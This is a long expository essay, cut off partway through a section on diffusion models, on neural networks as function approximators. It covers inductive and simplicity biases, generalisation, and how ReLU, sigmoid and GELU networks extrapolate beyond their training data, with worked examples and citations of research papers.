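# What neural networks learn as function approximation, and how training data shapes behaviour outside it

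## What it means to fit a function to examples

An artificial neural network is a formula that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each of ten kinds of object. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and training means tuning them until the outputs match a set of examples. A network in a textbook exercise has a handful of parameters and a large language model has many billions, but both are function approximators, as is a straight line fitted to data points.

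On one account, deep learning is mostly a matter of fitting a function to examples. What a trained network does with a new input depends on the examples and on the kinds of function that its architecture (the layout of the formula) and its training favour. The difficulty is that examples alone never determine what a function does on other inputs.

### Layers, loss and gradient descent

A network computes its output in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Without the nonlinear function, extra layers would not let the network represent any more functions, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

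Suppose we want to predict a taxi fare in euros from the length $x$ of the trip in kilometres. The function $f(x) = 2\max(0,x) - \max(0,x-5)$ is a small network with two ReLU units. The predicted fare rises by two euros per kilometre for the first five kilometres and by one euro per kilometre after that. More units would give more bends, but a ReLU network of any size is a piecewise-linear function.

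An even smaller example shows how the tuning works. The function $f(x) = wx$ has one parameter, and we fit it to two examples, a 1 km trip for 2 euros and a 2 km trip for 4. The loss is a number that measures the misfit. A common version is the mean squared error, which here is $L(w) = 2.5(w-2)^2$. If $w$ starts at 0, the loss is 10. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss, here −10, and moves the parameter a small step downhill. With a step size of 0.1, $w$ goes to 1 and the loss drops to 2.5. The next step takes $w$ to 1.5 and the loss to 0.625, and each further step halves the remaining distance to 2. Engineers training a real network adjust all the parameters at once in the same way. They usually compute each step from a small random batch of examples, which is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

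Suppose the examples are trip records from one city, where most trips are two to four kilometres, a few are nine, and none is shorter than one or longer than ten. The training distribution is the source of these examples, including how often it produces trips of each length. Its support is the range where trips occur, from one to ten kilometres. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the source would rarely or never produce it. A 9.9 km trip is a borderline case, while a 60 km trip to a distant airport is clearly OOD. Predicting the airport fare is extrapolation because the trip lies outside the support. If that trip has a flat price, adding more city records will not reveal it.

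Most learning theory sets the airport run aside by assuming that old and new inputs are all drawn independently from the same distribution. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. Most guarantees of generalisation, meaning good performance on inputs that were not among the examples, depend on it.

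### What a network can represent

In 1989 George Cybenko proved the best-known theorem about neural networks, and Kurt Hornik gave a more general version in 1991. Take any continuous function $g$ on a closed, bounded region, and any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$. Then there is a network with a single hidden layer,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

that stays within $\varepsilon$ of $g$ everywhere on the region. Here $\sigma$ is the nonlinear step, an S-shaped curve in Cybenko's version. In one dimension the idea is easy to picture. Subtracting one S-curve from another slightly to its right leaves a bump, and enough bumps of the right heights, side by side, will trace any continuous curve.

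This is the universal approximation theorem. It guarantees that good parameters exist, but not that gradient descent will find them, and the number of units $N$ may be enormous. It therefore does not show that networks can learn anything, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. As Guo, He and Morel (2026) point out in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, such theorems concern what networks can represent, not why they generalise from finite data. The theorem also applies only to a bounded region. A network that stays within a thousandth of the sine curve between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ can output any value at $3\pi$ without violating it.

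### Many functions, the same examples

The line $y = 2x$ fits both taxi records, but so does $y = 2x + c(x-1)(x-2)$ for every value of $c$, because the added term is zero at one kilometre and at two. For a 10 km trip these functions give $20 + 72c$ euros, which can be any number. A third record, at a distance of $a$ kilometres, would rule out all but one of these curves, but adding multiples of $(x-1)(x-2)(x-a)$ to the remaining curve gives a new infinite family that fits all three records. Fitting is underdetermined in this sense, since many functions fit the same examples equally well and differ elsewhere.

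Noise makes it even harder to tell which function produced the examples. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compares the sine function with its degree-9 Taylor polynomial. Between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ the two differ by at most about 0.01, but at $3\pi$ the polynomial is nearly 800 while the sine is still between −1 and 1. The paper then proves a limit on how reliably any such pair can be told apart. Let $\varepsilon$ be the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the two candidates inside the training window, $\sigma$ the size of the noise and $n$ the number of examples. No test on those examples can guarantee a probability above $\Phi(\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon/2\sigma)$ of picking the right candidate, whichever one is correct, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. With 100 examples and a gap one-fiftieth the size of the noise, the limit is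 54 per cent, barely better than guessing. Holding back some examples to check the fit does not help, because they come from the same window. With less noise, enough data would distinguish this pair, but infinitely many other candidates would remain.

So something besides the examples must determine which of the functions that fit them a learning method picks, and this is called inductive bias. Aguilar and colleagues show how much it can matter. They trained a network on the sine curve inside the window, and its error was 0.3 per cent there and 155.9 per cent between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. They then gave an identical network $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs instead of $x$ itself, and the error was 0.3 per cent in both places. The experimenters had built the answer into these inputs, which repeat every $2\pi$, so points beyond the window fall among points the network has already fitted. If the true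 function had been the polynomial, the same predictions would have been off by 99.8 per cent.

An inductive bias can be hard, excluding some functions altogether, or soft, ranking some functions above others. Many useful inductive biases concern symmetry. Rotating a molecule does not change its energy, so a network that predicts energies should give the same output for every orientation. This property, $f(g \cdot x) = f(x)$ for every rotation $g$, is called invariance. A function is equivariant if its output changes in a way that corresponds to the change in its input, so that $f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$. For example, a convolutional layer, the standard component of older image networks, is equivariant to shifts because it applies the same small filter at every position in an image. If the image shifts three pixels to the right, so does the layer's output.

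A designer does not have to build such symmetries into an architecture. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reports that networks with only a soft preference for rotational symmetry did about as well on molecules as networks with the symmetry built in, and much better on data that were only approximately symmetric. Vision transformers are more general and have no such constraint, yet after training they can be closer to exact shift-equivariance than convolutional networks, in which sampling artefacts break the symmetry.

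### More parameters than examples

If a network has more parameters than training examples, a vast number of parameter settings will fit the examples perfectly, and most of the resulting functions will give meaningless outputs on other inputs. This underdetermination seems as if it should prevent large networks from generalizing.

The classical remedy was to keep the set of available functions small. In 1971, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis made this precise by measuring the capacity of a set of functions as the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. With enough examples, the error on the training data is guaranteed to be close to the true error for every function in the set at once, but only if the capacity is finite. Practitioners concluded that a model able to fit anything will overfit, matching the accidents of its examples and failing on new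 ones.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that this lesson applies poorly to neural networks. They trained a convolutional network with about 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. With the true labels, the network reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training images and between 86 and 89 per cent on new ones. When they replaced every training label with a random one and changed nothing else, the network again reached 100 per cent on the training images but scored 9.78 per cent on new ones, about what guessing would give. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in a thousand categories, a larger network fitted 95.20 per cent of the random labels.

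The two runs differed in their data. An explanation that mentions only the set of available functions, the number of parameters or the optimiser applies equally to both, so it can't explain why one network generalised and the other did not. The usual methods for preventing overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights, don't explain it either, since switching them off reduced accuracy by only a few percentage points.

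A second finding, called double descent, pointed the same way. As the number of parameters grows, error on new inputs first falls and then rises, as the classical picture predicts. If the number keeps growing past the point where the network fits every example, the error often falls again. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes this second fall. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues made double descent famous in 2019, although Wilson traces it back at least to physicists' work of 1989. Error peaks when a model has just enough parameters to pass through every point, because there is essentially one function that does so, and it has to bend sharply to fit the noise. With many more parameters, many functions fit every point, and training can end at a smoother one.

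Wilson argues that none of this is special to neural networks. The example is a polynomial $\sum_j w_j x^j$ of degree 150, fitted by minimising the misfit plus a penalty $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$ with $\gamma > 1$, which penalises higher powers more heavily. The model is flexible enough to pass through every point of pure noise, but when a simple function fits the data, the result is simple. For example, fitting it to data from a straight line gives a straight line.

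### A bias towards simple functions

Nobody adds an explicit penalty like the polynomial's to a neural network, so if networks have a similar tendency, it must arise in some other way.

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, proposed that neural networks generalize because of their architecture. Many parameter settings give the same function, but some functions have far more settings than others. When the parameters are chosen at random, before any training, simple functions turn up far more often than complicated ones.

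*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studied functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of the 128 possible strings of seven bits. Training on 64 of the strings leaves $2^{64}$ functions, about twenty billion billion, that fit perfectly and differ on the rest. A learner that chose among them at random would do no better than chance on the other 64 strings. Networks trained by SGD did far better when the target function was simple. The paper measured complexity by how well a standard compression method shrinks the function's table of outputs.

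Mingard and colleagues argue that two effects cancel out. The number of functions of complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so complex functions far outnumber simple ones. But the probability that a random network computes any particular function falls roughly as $2^{-K}$, so the network is about equally likely to land at any level of complexity. They then weakened the bias towards simple functions by drawing the initial weights from a distribution eight times as wide. The altered networks still favoured the simplest functions by a factor of about $10^{25}$ over the average function, but this was not enough to offset the growth in numbers, and they generalised much worse on simple targets. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets. The intervention matters because earlier work had mostly observed the bias without being able to change it much. The same pattern appeared on two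 standard image collections, although the full calculation was not feasible there. Mingard and colleagues claim to explain only why large networks generalise at all, not why one good design outperforms another.

A rival explanation is that networks generalise because of gradient descent. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) compared the two explanations in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. For networks with weights of +1 or −1, they estimated how many of the parameter settings that fit the training data perfectly reach each level of test accuracy. With 30 handwritten digits as training data, a typical perfectly fitting setting of their base network classified 28.5 per cent of new digits correctly, compared with 58.7 per cent for gradient descent. With 600 digits, the figures were 75.0 and 88.5 per cent. Across three architectures and two datasets, the gap generally narrowed as training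 data increased. They conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce and that architecture matters more as data increase.

This conclusion looks somewhat stronger when the gap is measured in percentage points than when it is measured as a ratio of errors. On the digits, the typical network that fit the training examples made 1.7 times as many errors as the gradient-trained one at 30 examples and 2.2 times as many at 600. On pictures of clothing, the ratio fell. Still, at least for small datasets and these rather artificial networks, the results fit poorly with Wilson's stronger view that the optimiser's own bias is unlikely to play a major role.

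### What "simple" means

Researchers in this debate use the word "simple" in different senses. In the classical theory, it describes a set of functions, and the link between the set's simplicity and generalisation was proved. Newer explanations call individual functions simple, and Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem links this property to generalisation.

Wilson would reply that there is one. Let $R(h)$ be the true error rate of a function $h$, $\hat R(h)$ its error rate on $n$ training examples, and $K(h)$ the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

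$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For a network of 1.65 million parameters stored at 32 bits each and trained on 50,000 images, the bound guarantees only that the error rate is below about 1,900 per cent, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. If the same network can be compressed to 10,000 bits without losing accuracy, the bound falls to a useful 26 per cent. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6 per cent for an actual network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10.

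The theorem is sound, but it holds for any ranking of functions fixed before seeing the data, and ranking by program length is only one option. If contorted functions got the short codes, the bound would favour those instead. The bound is therefore useful only if the ranking was a good guess in advance. Wilson openly makes the further claim that short programs are a good guess for photographs and text. Decent evidence supports this, but it is a claim about the world that the theorem doesn't prove, so the complaint survives in a narrower form. The bound also assumes that new inputs come from the training distribution, so it doesn't apply to the airport run.

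Another problem is that nobody can compute the shortest program. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews substitutes, including the size of the weights, the number of linear pieces and the sharpness of the loss around the final parameters. Several of these change when the same function is written with different parameters. The paper's own measure is based on the polynomial degree needed to match a network's output along straight paths between data points. In one family of fine-tuned image models, this measure rose with the gap between training and test accuracy while sharpness fell, so the two measures gave opposite rankings of the same networks by simplicity.

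Simpler functions are not always better. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used an outer training loop to design the nonlinear step for each dataset. For image classification, the loop produced steps very similar to the standard choices. For tables of mixed data and for predicting numerical values, it produced steps that led to more complicated functions and higher accuracy.

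The function that training favours can also change with the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest total description, counting both the function and whatever it fails to predict. With few examples, a crude shortcut gives the shortest total, such as identifying cows by the grass in the background. With more examples, a more complicated function can give a shorter total because its better predictions save more length than its complexity adds. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks went through the same sequence of solutions as ideal compressors. A network that relies on grass will do well on ordinary photographs but misclassify a cow on a beach.

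### Deep learning as a map between distributions

The programmer Zack M. Davis states this account briefly in his 2024 essay *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*. The title ends with a deliberately dry name for deep neural networks. Davis says the technique suits tasks that one can think of as "a function from one data distribution to another". For example, reading handwriting maps arrays of pixels to digits, and a language model maps the text so far to the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

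On this view, a loss function has no meaning apart from the data it is applied to. When a statistician fits a line by least squares, the loss determines how the points affect the choice of line, but the line contains no representation of squared error. Davis responds to the question of what minimising mean squared error implies by asking what the error is measured on. The same loss yields a fare predictor from taxi records and a digit reader from scanned envelopes. Davis sums this up as "the model is the dataset" and uses it to challenge the idea that training produces an inner agent, without claiming that it never could.

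Taken literally, the slogan is too strong. In the sine experiment the training data were the same and the two networks parted company at the edge of the window. A result by Pedro Domingos, which Guo and colleagues extend, gives a more exact version. Write $f_t$ for the network after gradient descent has run, in very small steps, for a time $t$. When training stops at time $T$,

$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) - \int_0^T \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} g_n(t)\,K_t(x,x_n)\Big)\,dt.$$

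The output for a new input $x$ is the untrained network's output plus a correction from each of the $N$ training examples. The factor $g_n(t)$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, measures how wrong the network still was on example $x_n$ at time $t$. The factor $K_t(x,x_n)$ measures how much a parameter change that alters the output for $x_n$ also alters the output for $x$. Through $K_t$, the architecture governs which inputs each correction affects. Guo and colleagues show that a similar formula holds on average for SGD and its common variants. Because $K_t$ changes during training, nobody can evaluate the sum without first training the network.

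Applying this account to a particular network means answering four questions. Which outputs did the data fix, and for which inputs? Which of the functions that fit the data did the architecture favour? How did the network behave on inputs outside the data? Could someone who knew the data and the architecture have predicted that behaviour? The last question is the most demanding, because "it fitted some function" is true whatever the network does.

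## Small networks beyond the edge of their data

We can work out on paper what a network with one input and a few ReLU units does outside its training data.

### Why a ReLU network ends in straight lines

A ReLU unit $\max(0, wx+b)$ is on when $wx+b$ is positive, and it then outputs that value. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. It switches between the two at $x=-b/w$. For a given input, the units that are off contribute nothing and the units that are on compute plain weighted sums, so the network reduces to one formula, $f(x)=Vx+a$, however many layers it has. The formula changes only where some unit switches on or off.

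With several inputs, the points that share an on/off pattern form a convex region with flat sides. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ patterns, so the number of regions is finite. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) show in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the output of any ReLU network, trained or untrained, eventually follows a straight line along any ray. A straight path cannot leave a convex region and later re-enter it, so a ray passes through each region at most once. After finitely many crossings, it stays in one region, where the output is linear.

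Suppose we fit $x^2$ on $[-3,3]$ with straight pieces that meet the curve at the integers. Writing $r(x)$ for $\max(0,x)$, six units are enough:

$$f(x) = r(x)+r(-x)+2r(x-1)+2r(-x-1)+2r(x-2)+2r(-x-2).$$

The error never exceeds 0.25 inside the window. Between 2 and 3, the units $r(x)$, $r(x-1)$ and $r(x-2)$ are all on, and the slope is $1+2+2=5$. No unit switches on or off beyond 2, so the slope stays at 5 for all larger $x$. At $x=6$ the network gives $6+10+8=24$, while the true value is 36. At $x=100$ it gives 494 instead of 10,000.

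Using finer pieces barely improves the prediction. If the pieces have width $h$, the last slope is $6-h$ and the prediction at $x=6$ is $27-3h$, so even a perfect fit inside the window gives 27. More data has a similar limit. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks with twelve hidden units on the same curve, using between 5 and 150 examples. The error inside the window fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of bends in use rose only from ten to twelve. The extra examples mostly moved the bends to better places.

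### When the line begins, and when it is right

The geometry guarantees only that the output eventually becomes straight. A ReLU network could fit examples between −3 and 3 and still bend at 50 and at 5,000. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that the outputs of trained networks become nearly straight almost immediately outside the data. Straight lines fitted to the outputs there explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in every case. The paper also proves a version of this result for an idealised two-layer network that is infinitely wide and trained by gradient descent with infinitesimal steps. The slope of its output along a ray from the origin approaches its final value at a rate of $1/t$, where $t$ is the distance from the origin.

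ReLU networks should therefore fail on most curved targets, and Xu and colleagues saw them fail on quadratics, cosines and square roots. The networks did well on linear targets, but only if the training inputs covered every direction from the origin. Ordinary linear regression needs only $d$ independent examples to determine a linear function of $d$ inputs. A ReLU network can bend at the origin, so its slope on one side need not match its slope on the other. The smallest training set for which Xu and colleagues proved exact recovery has $2d$ examples, one along each of $d$ perpendicular directions and one in each opposite direction. When they restricted some coordinates to positive values during training, the errors outside the data became much larger.

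A ReLU network can also extrapolate a target with a corner, such as $|x|$, which consists of two straight pieces. When trained on an interval around zero, it continues the function with almost no error. A sawtooth with fifty teeth is also made of straight pieces, but as Rocha and colleagues point out, a network trained on three teeth will not produce the other forty-seven. To extrapolate correctly, the network must be able to represent the target exactly, and the data must contain all of the target's bends. Someone who knows the architecture and the data can therefore predict roughly what the network will output far from the data, but not whether that output will be correct, because that depends on the target, which nobody knows in practice.

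Designers sometimes know part of the function a network has to learn. Each step of a shortest-path calculation adds the length of an edge, which is linear, and takes a minimum, which is nonlinear. If the designer builds the minimum into the network, the trained parts only have to learn a linear function. Xu and colleagues found that networks designed this way could handle graphs of sizes and structures absent from training.

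### Smooth units

S-shaped units such as tanh and the sigmoid flatten out in both directions. In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) proved that a one-input network of such units approaches a constant exponentially fast as $x$ goes to plus or minus infinity. Their informal summary places this levelling-off at the border of the training data, which is too strong, because the speed depends on the weights. The sigmoid network that Rocha and colleagues fitted to $x^2$ on $[-3,3]$ kept rising past the edge value of 9 and levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

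A single GELU unit, a smoothed ReLU common in language models, grows on one side and flattens on the other, but a network of them can grow on both. Rocha and colleagues trained a network of 64 GELU units on the same curve. Thirty-four units had positive input weights and grew to the right, and the other thirty grew to the left, so the network grew in both directions. At $x=200$ its output was about 1,100, where the true value is 40,000. Of the fifteen networks they trained at various widths, fourteen grew in both directions, and the exception fit the curve poorly.

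When Dakhmouche and Gorji added together sigmoid networks of different depths, the error on a sine wave continued past the training data fell from 1.172 to 0.082. But a sum of sigmoid networks also levels off, so the improvement can last only for a limited distance.

### Sine wave or polynomial

A sine wave neither becomes linear nor levels off, so none of these networks can follow it indefinitely. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, fitted $\sin x$ with ReLU and tanh networks, which matched the training points but did not repeat the wave beyond them. They proposed a unit called Snake, which adds a squared sine wave to its input, and proved that a wide enough Snake network can approximate any well-behaved periodic function on the whole line.

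Like the universal approximation theorem, this proof shows that good parameters exist, but training may not find them. In the experiments of *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022), training often drove the frequency as high as possible and missed the values that matched the wave. When the frequency was trainable, the networks failed even to learn the Snake function from examples.

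A slightly wrong frequency can greatly increase a network's error outside the training window, even when the fit inside it is good. On a synthetic periodic task, Aguilar and colleagues supplied a network with sines and cosines whose frequency was off by 10 per cent. The error outside the window was 0.258, compared with 0.008 for the right frequency and 0.554 for raw inputs. Inside the window, the wrong frequency gave a lower error than the right one, 0.004 against 0.008.

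One reading outside the window can be more useful than thousands inside it for telling the sine from its degree-9 Taylor polynomial. Between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, the typical gap between the two functions is about 0.0014. If every reading carries random noise of size 0.1, the theorem of Aguilar and colleagues implies that a test needs at least about 50,000 readings from inside the window to guarantee a 95 per cent chance of picking the right function. A single reading at $2\pi$ would be enough, because the sine is 0 there and the polynomial is about 11.9, a gap more than a hundred times the noise.

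The claim that no test inside the data can separate the two candidates therefore holds only when noise hides the difference between them. With exact readings and only these two candidates, one reading at $x=3$ would tell them apart. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem has no force in their own noise-free sine experiment.

Even there, cross-validation, the usual way of choosing between models, can pick the wrong one. It repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and scores it on the rest. Aguilar and colleagues used it to choose among four sets of inputs for a sine target, and in 56 of 300 trials it picked a set of polynomial terms. They then scored each candidate on a narrow strip just beyond the range it was fitted on, and this picked the sine and cosine inputs every time. The strip helps because the candidates begin to diverge there, but a candidate that diverged only further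 out would still pass.

The choice of inputs determines how a network continues beyond the window because it limits which continuations are possible. A network that receives only $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ has to give the same output at $2\pi$ as at 0, so it cannot follow the polynomial up to 11.9. A method that fits sums of powers of $x$ can follow the polynomial but cannot keep repeating as the sine does. In the same experiments, one such method recovered the polynomial exactly from polynomial data, but its error on the sine beyond the window was over 9,999 per cent. The choice of inputs also matters for a network whose training is already over. TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of data, had an error beyond the window of 226.2 per cent when given raw $x$ and 0.1 per cent when given $\sin x$ and $\cos x$, with identical weights.

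Choosing good inputs does not always make a neural network extrapolate well. The functions $x^2$ and $4^{x-1}$ agree at $x=1$ and $x=2$ and stay close in between, but at $x=10$ they are 100 and 262,144. If we take logarithms of both input and output, $x^2$ becomes a straight line. A least-squares line fitted to noisy logarithms of data from $x=1$ to $x=2$ predicted $x^2$ up to $x=10$ with an error of 3.2 per cent, while a neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 83.3 per cent. The network still had to extrapolate because logarithms, unlike sines and cosines, do not repeat.

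### Drift towards a constant

Large networks that take images or text often behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) trained networks on seven image datasets and one dataset of Amazon reviews, then tested them on inputs such as blurred faces, sketches and reviews by other users. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training set. A score of 0.5 meant the classifier could not tell the two sets apart, and a score of 1 meant it always could.

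As the score rose, the networks' predictions moved towards a constant close to the best answer one could give without looking at the input. That best answer is the average training label for a network trained on squared error, and the share of each class in the training data for a classifier.

Kang and colleagues propose a mechanism with two parts, both of which they measured in trained networks. First, the weights in the later layers respond mainly to a few directions in activation space, the space of internal number vectors, and training inputs produce vectors that lie largely along those directions. An unfamiliar input produces a vector that lies more outside them, so multiplying it by the weights gives a smaller result. This effect compounds from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the biases, the constants that the units add to their sums. Second, these biases, run through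 the remaining layers on their own, give roughly the best constant answer. Their theory covers a simplified ReLU network with one bias, which depends on the labels of the training examples that the network classifies by the narrowest margin. This bias matches the best constant answer only if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset.

The drift has exceptions. Adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to cause errors, produced larger internal vectors than normal images and pushed the outputs away from the constant. In a network trained to guess ages from faces, blurring the photographs moved the predictions towards the constant, but adding speckled noise made the network predict higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The Amazon result may exaggerate the drift. To strengthen the shift, Kang and colleagues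 kept only the new reviews that the network misclassified, and networks tend to be less confident about inputs they get wrong.

Where the drift does occur, the training labels determine which output the network drifts towards. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict rewards on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The average reward for naming any given class is −3.5, so the best constant prediction favours abstaining. As they added noise to the photographs, the network abstained more often. A standard classifier trained on the same photographs almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label.

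Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU classifier becomes more confident far from its data. Along a ray, each class score eventually becomes a straight line, and these lines almost always have different slopes. The gap between the top score and the others therefore grows without limit, and the probability the network assigns to the top class tends to 1.

The two results concern different ways an input can be far from the training data. Suppose training has produced the function $f(x_1,x_2)=0.5+\max(0,x_1)$, with no weight on $x_2$ because $x_2$ hardly varied in the data. The input $(10,0)$ gives 10.5 because the network learned to use $x_1$, while $(0,10)$ gives only the constant 0.5 because it did not learn to use $x_2$. A number such as a distance can increase indefinitely, but a pixel has a maximum brightness, so an unfamiliar photograph is usually a new pattern of about the same overall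 size. Hein and colleagues note that, for this reason, their theorem does not directly apply to images. The theory of Kang and colleagues assumes inputs of bounded size.

Rocha and colleagues add that many large networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the internal vectors and keep them from growing. They limit the claim of linear growth to networks that predict unbounded numbers without such layers. But normalisation cannot be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues found the same shrinking vectors in networks without normalisation layers.

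Hein and colleagues also tried to remove the overconfidence through training, by making half the images in each batch noise and penalising any confident answer on them. The network became less confident on noise and also on photographs from unrelated collections. In effect, they had extended the training data to kinds of input it had not covered, which determined some of the network's behaviour there.

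### What a guarantee has to assume

Any guarantee about extrapolation has to restrict the target function, because otherwise the function could take any values outside the data. A common approach in learning theory assumes little about the target and bounds the error on a new input distribution by the error on the training distribution plus a term for the distance between the two. More data does not reduce the distance term, so these bounds are informative only when the distributions are close.

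Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, prove guarantees for large shifts by assuming much more. Their target functions are holomorphic, meaning they extend smoothly to complex-valued inputs. Functions of a single input show why this assumption is not enough for stability. Suppose the examples come from $[-1,1]$ and we want predictions on $[-\omega,\omega]$. Let $\zeta=\omega+\sqrt{\omega^2-1}$, and let $\rho$ measure how far the function extends into the complex plane. A polynomial of degree $n$ can achieve an error of about $n(\zeta/\rho)^n$, which shrinks as $n$ grows if $\zeta<\rho$. But errors in the fit on $[-1,1]$ can grow by a factor of up to about $n\zeta^n$ outside it. For $\omega=1.25$, $\zeta$ is 2, so at degree 10 the factor is about 10,000. A lower degree limits this amplification, but the error falls much more slowly.

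The new theorems cover functions of very many inputs, in the idealised case infinitely many. They assume that later inputs matter less and less. A number $b_i$ measures how rough the function is in its $i$-th input, and these numbers must fall quickly. If they do, a suitable model trained on $m$ examples from the cube $[-1,1]$ in every input has an error that shrinks roughly as $m^{1-1/p}$ anywhere in the larger cube $[-\omega,\omega]$. The power is the same as inside the training cube. Here $p$ lies between 0 and 1, and it can be smaller if the $b_i$ fall faster. The larger cube must also satisfy

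$$(\zeta^{2/p-1}-1)\sum_i b_i<\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a fixed allowance in the definition of the function class. With $p=1/2$ the error falls roughly as $1/m$. Extending the cube by a quarter then requires the $b_i$ to add up to less than a seventh of $\varepsilon$.

If the $b_i$ fall fast enough, the sides of the box can even grow without limit from one input to the next. For example, if $b_i=c/i^4$ with a small enough $c$, the $i$-th input can range over $[-i,i]$, and the error outside the training cube still shrinks at close to $m^{-2/3}$, compared with about $m^{-3}$ inside it. Adcock and colleagues call this a "blessing of high dimensionality", but the advantage is relative to the speed of fitting inside the training region. With one input, that fitting is exponentially fast, and stable extrapolation is much slower. The gap is smaller with infinitely many inputs because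 fitting inside the training cube is already slow.

The theorem also uses an unusual kind of network, with tanh units and hidden weights restricted to certain values, chosen so that the network imitates a polynomial. These networks grow with the number of examples while the box stays fixed, so the result does not conflict with the proof that any one tanh network eventually flattens out. In experiments with an ordinary network on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing, the error outside the training range also fell as data increased, which is consistent with the theorem but not implied by it.

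These guarantees apply to almost the opposite set of functions from those a ReLU network extrapolates well. They cover $x^2$, which is holomorphic everywhere, but a ReLU network fails on it outside the data. A ReLU network continues $|x|$ almost perfectly, although the theorem does not apply there because $|x|$ has a corner. The theorems also count against a strong claim by Rocha and colleagues that a model generalises outside its data only when it computes a structure equivalent to the process that generated the data. The fitted polynomials are always approximations, yet their error outside the data can be made arbitrarily small.

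Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026), in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, instead assume that the error of the fit, meaning the difference between the true and fitted functions, belongs to a known finite-dimensional family, such as polynomials up to a given degree. One can then calculate the worst possible ratio of the mean squared error outside the data to the error inside, without any measurements outside. For example, suppose the difference is some multiple of $x^2$, the data cover $[-1,1]$ and the predictions cover $[1,2]$. The average of $x^4$ is $1/5$ on the first interval and $31/5$ on the second, so the mean squared error is 31 times as large outside, whatever the multiple. For larger families, the worst ratio is the largest eigenvalue of a problem built from similar averages. Wei and colleagues proved that, for polynomials and sums of fixed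 waves, this ratio grows no faster than a power of the distance from the data.

They tested the idea on five physical systems that change abruptly at a critical point, using data from one side to predict the other. The assumption holds exactly for only one of the five, a model of a magnet, but the bound held in practice for all five. In the four systems with a known critical point to recover, polynomial regression located it to within 5 per cent, while a standard neural network was off by 11 to 34 per cent.

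The network had the lowest prediction error on one system, a layer of fluid heated from below. Its training data came from strong heating, where the fluid circulates. Under weak heating, the fluid is still and its temperature profile doesn't change with the heating strength. The network's tanh units flattened out beyond the training data, so its predictions barely changed, which happened to be nearly correct. But its estimate of the heating strength at which circulation begins was about twice as far off as polynomial regression's.

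## Image generators that recombine their training images

A diffusion model is a network that generates images by removing noise. Unlike most networks, it has an exact formula for the function that best fits its training data. A network that learned this function could only reproduce its training images. Trained diffusion models generate new images, so they must have learned a different function. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) largely identifies that function for small convolutional networks.

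### Noise and the score

Training starts by spoiling images. Write $x$ for a training image, treated as a long list of pixel values, and mix it with noise:

$$y=\sqrt{a}\,x+\sqrt{1-a}\,\eta.$$

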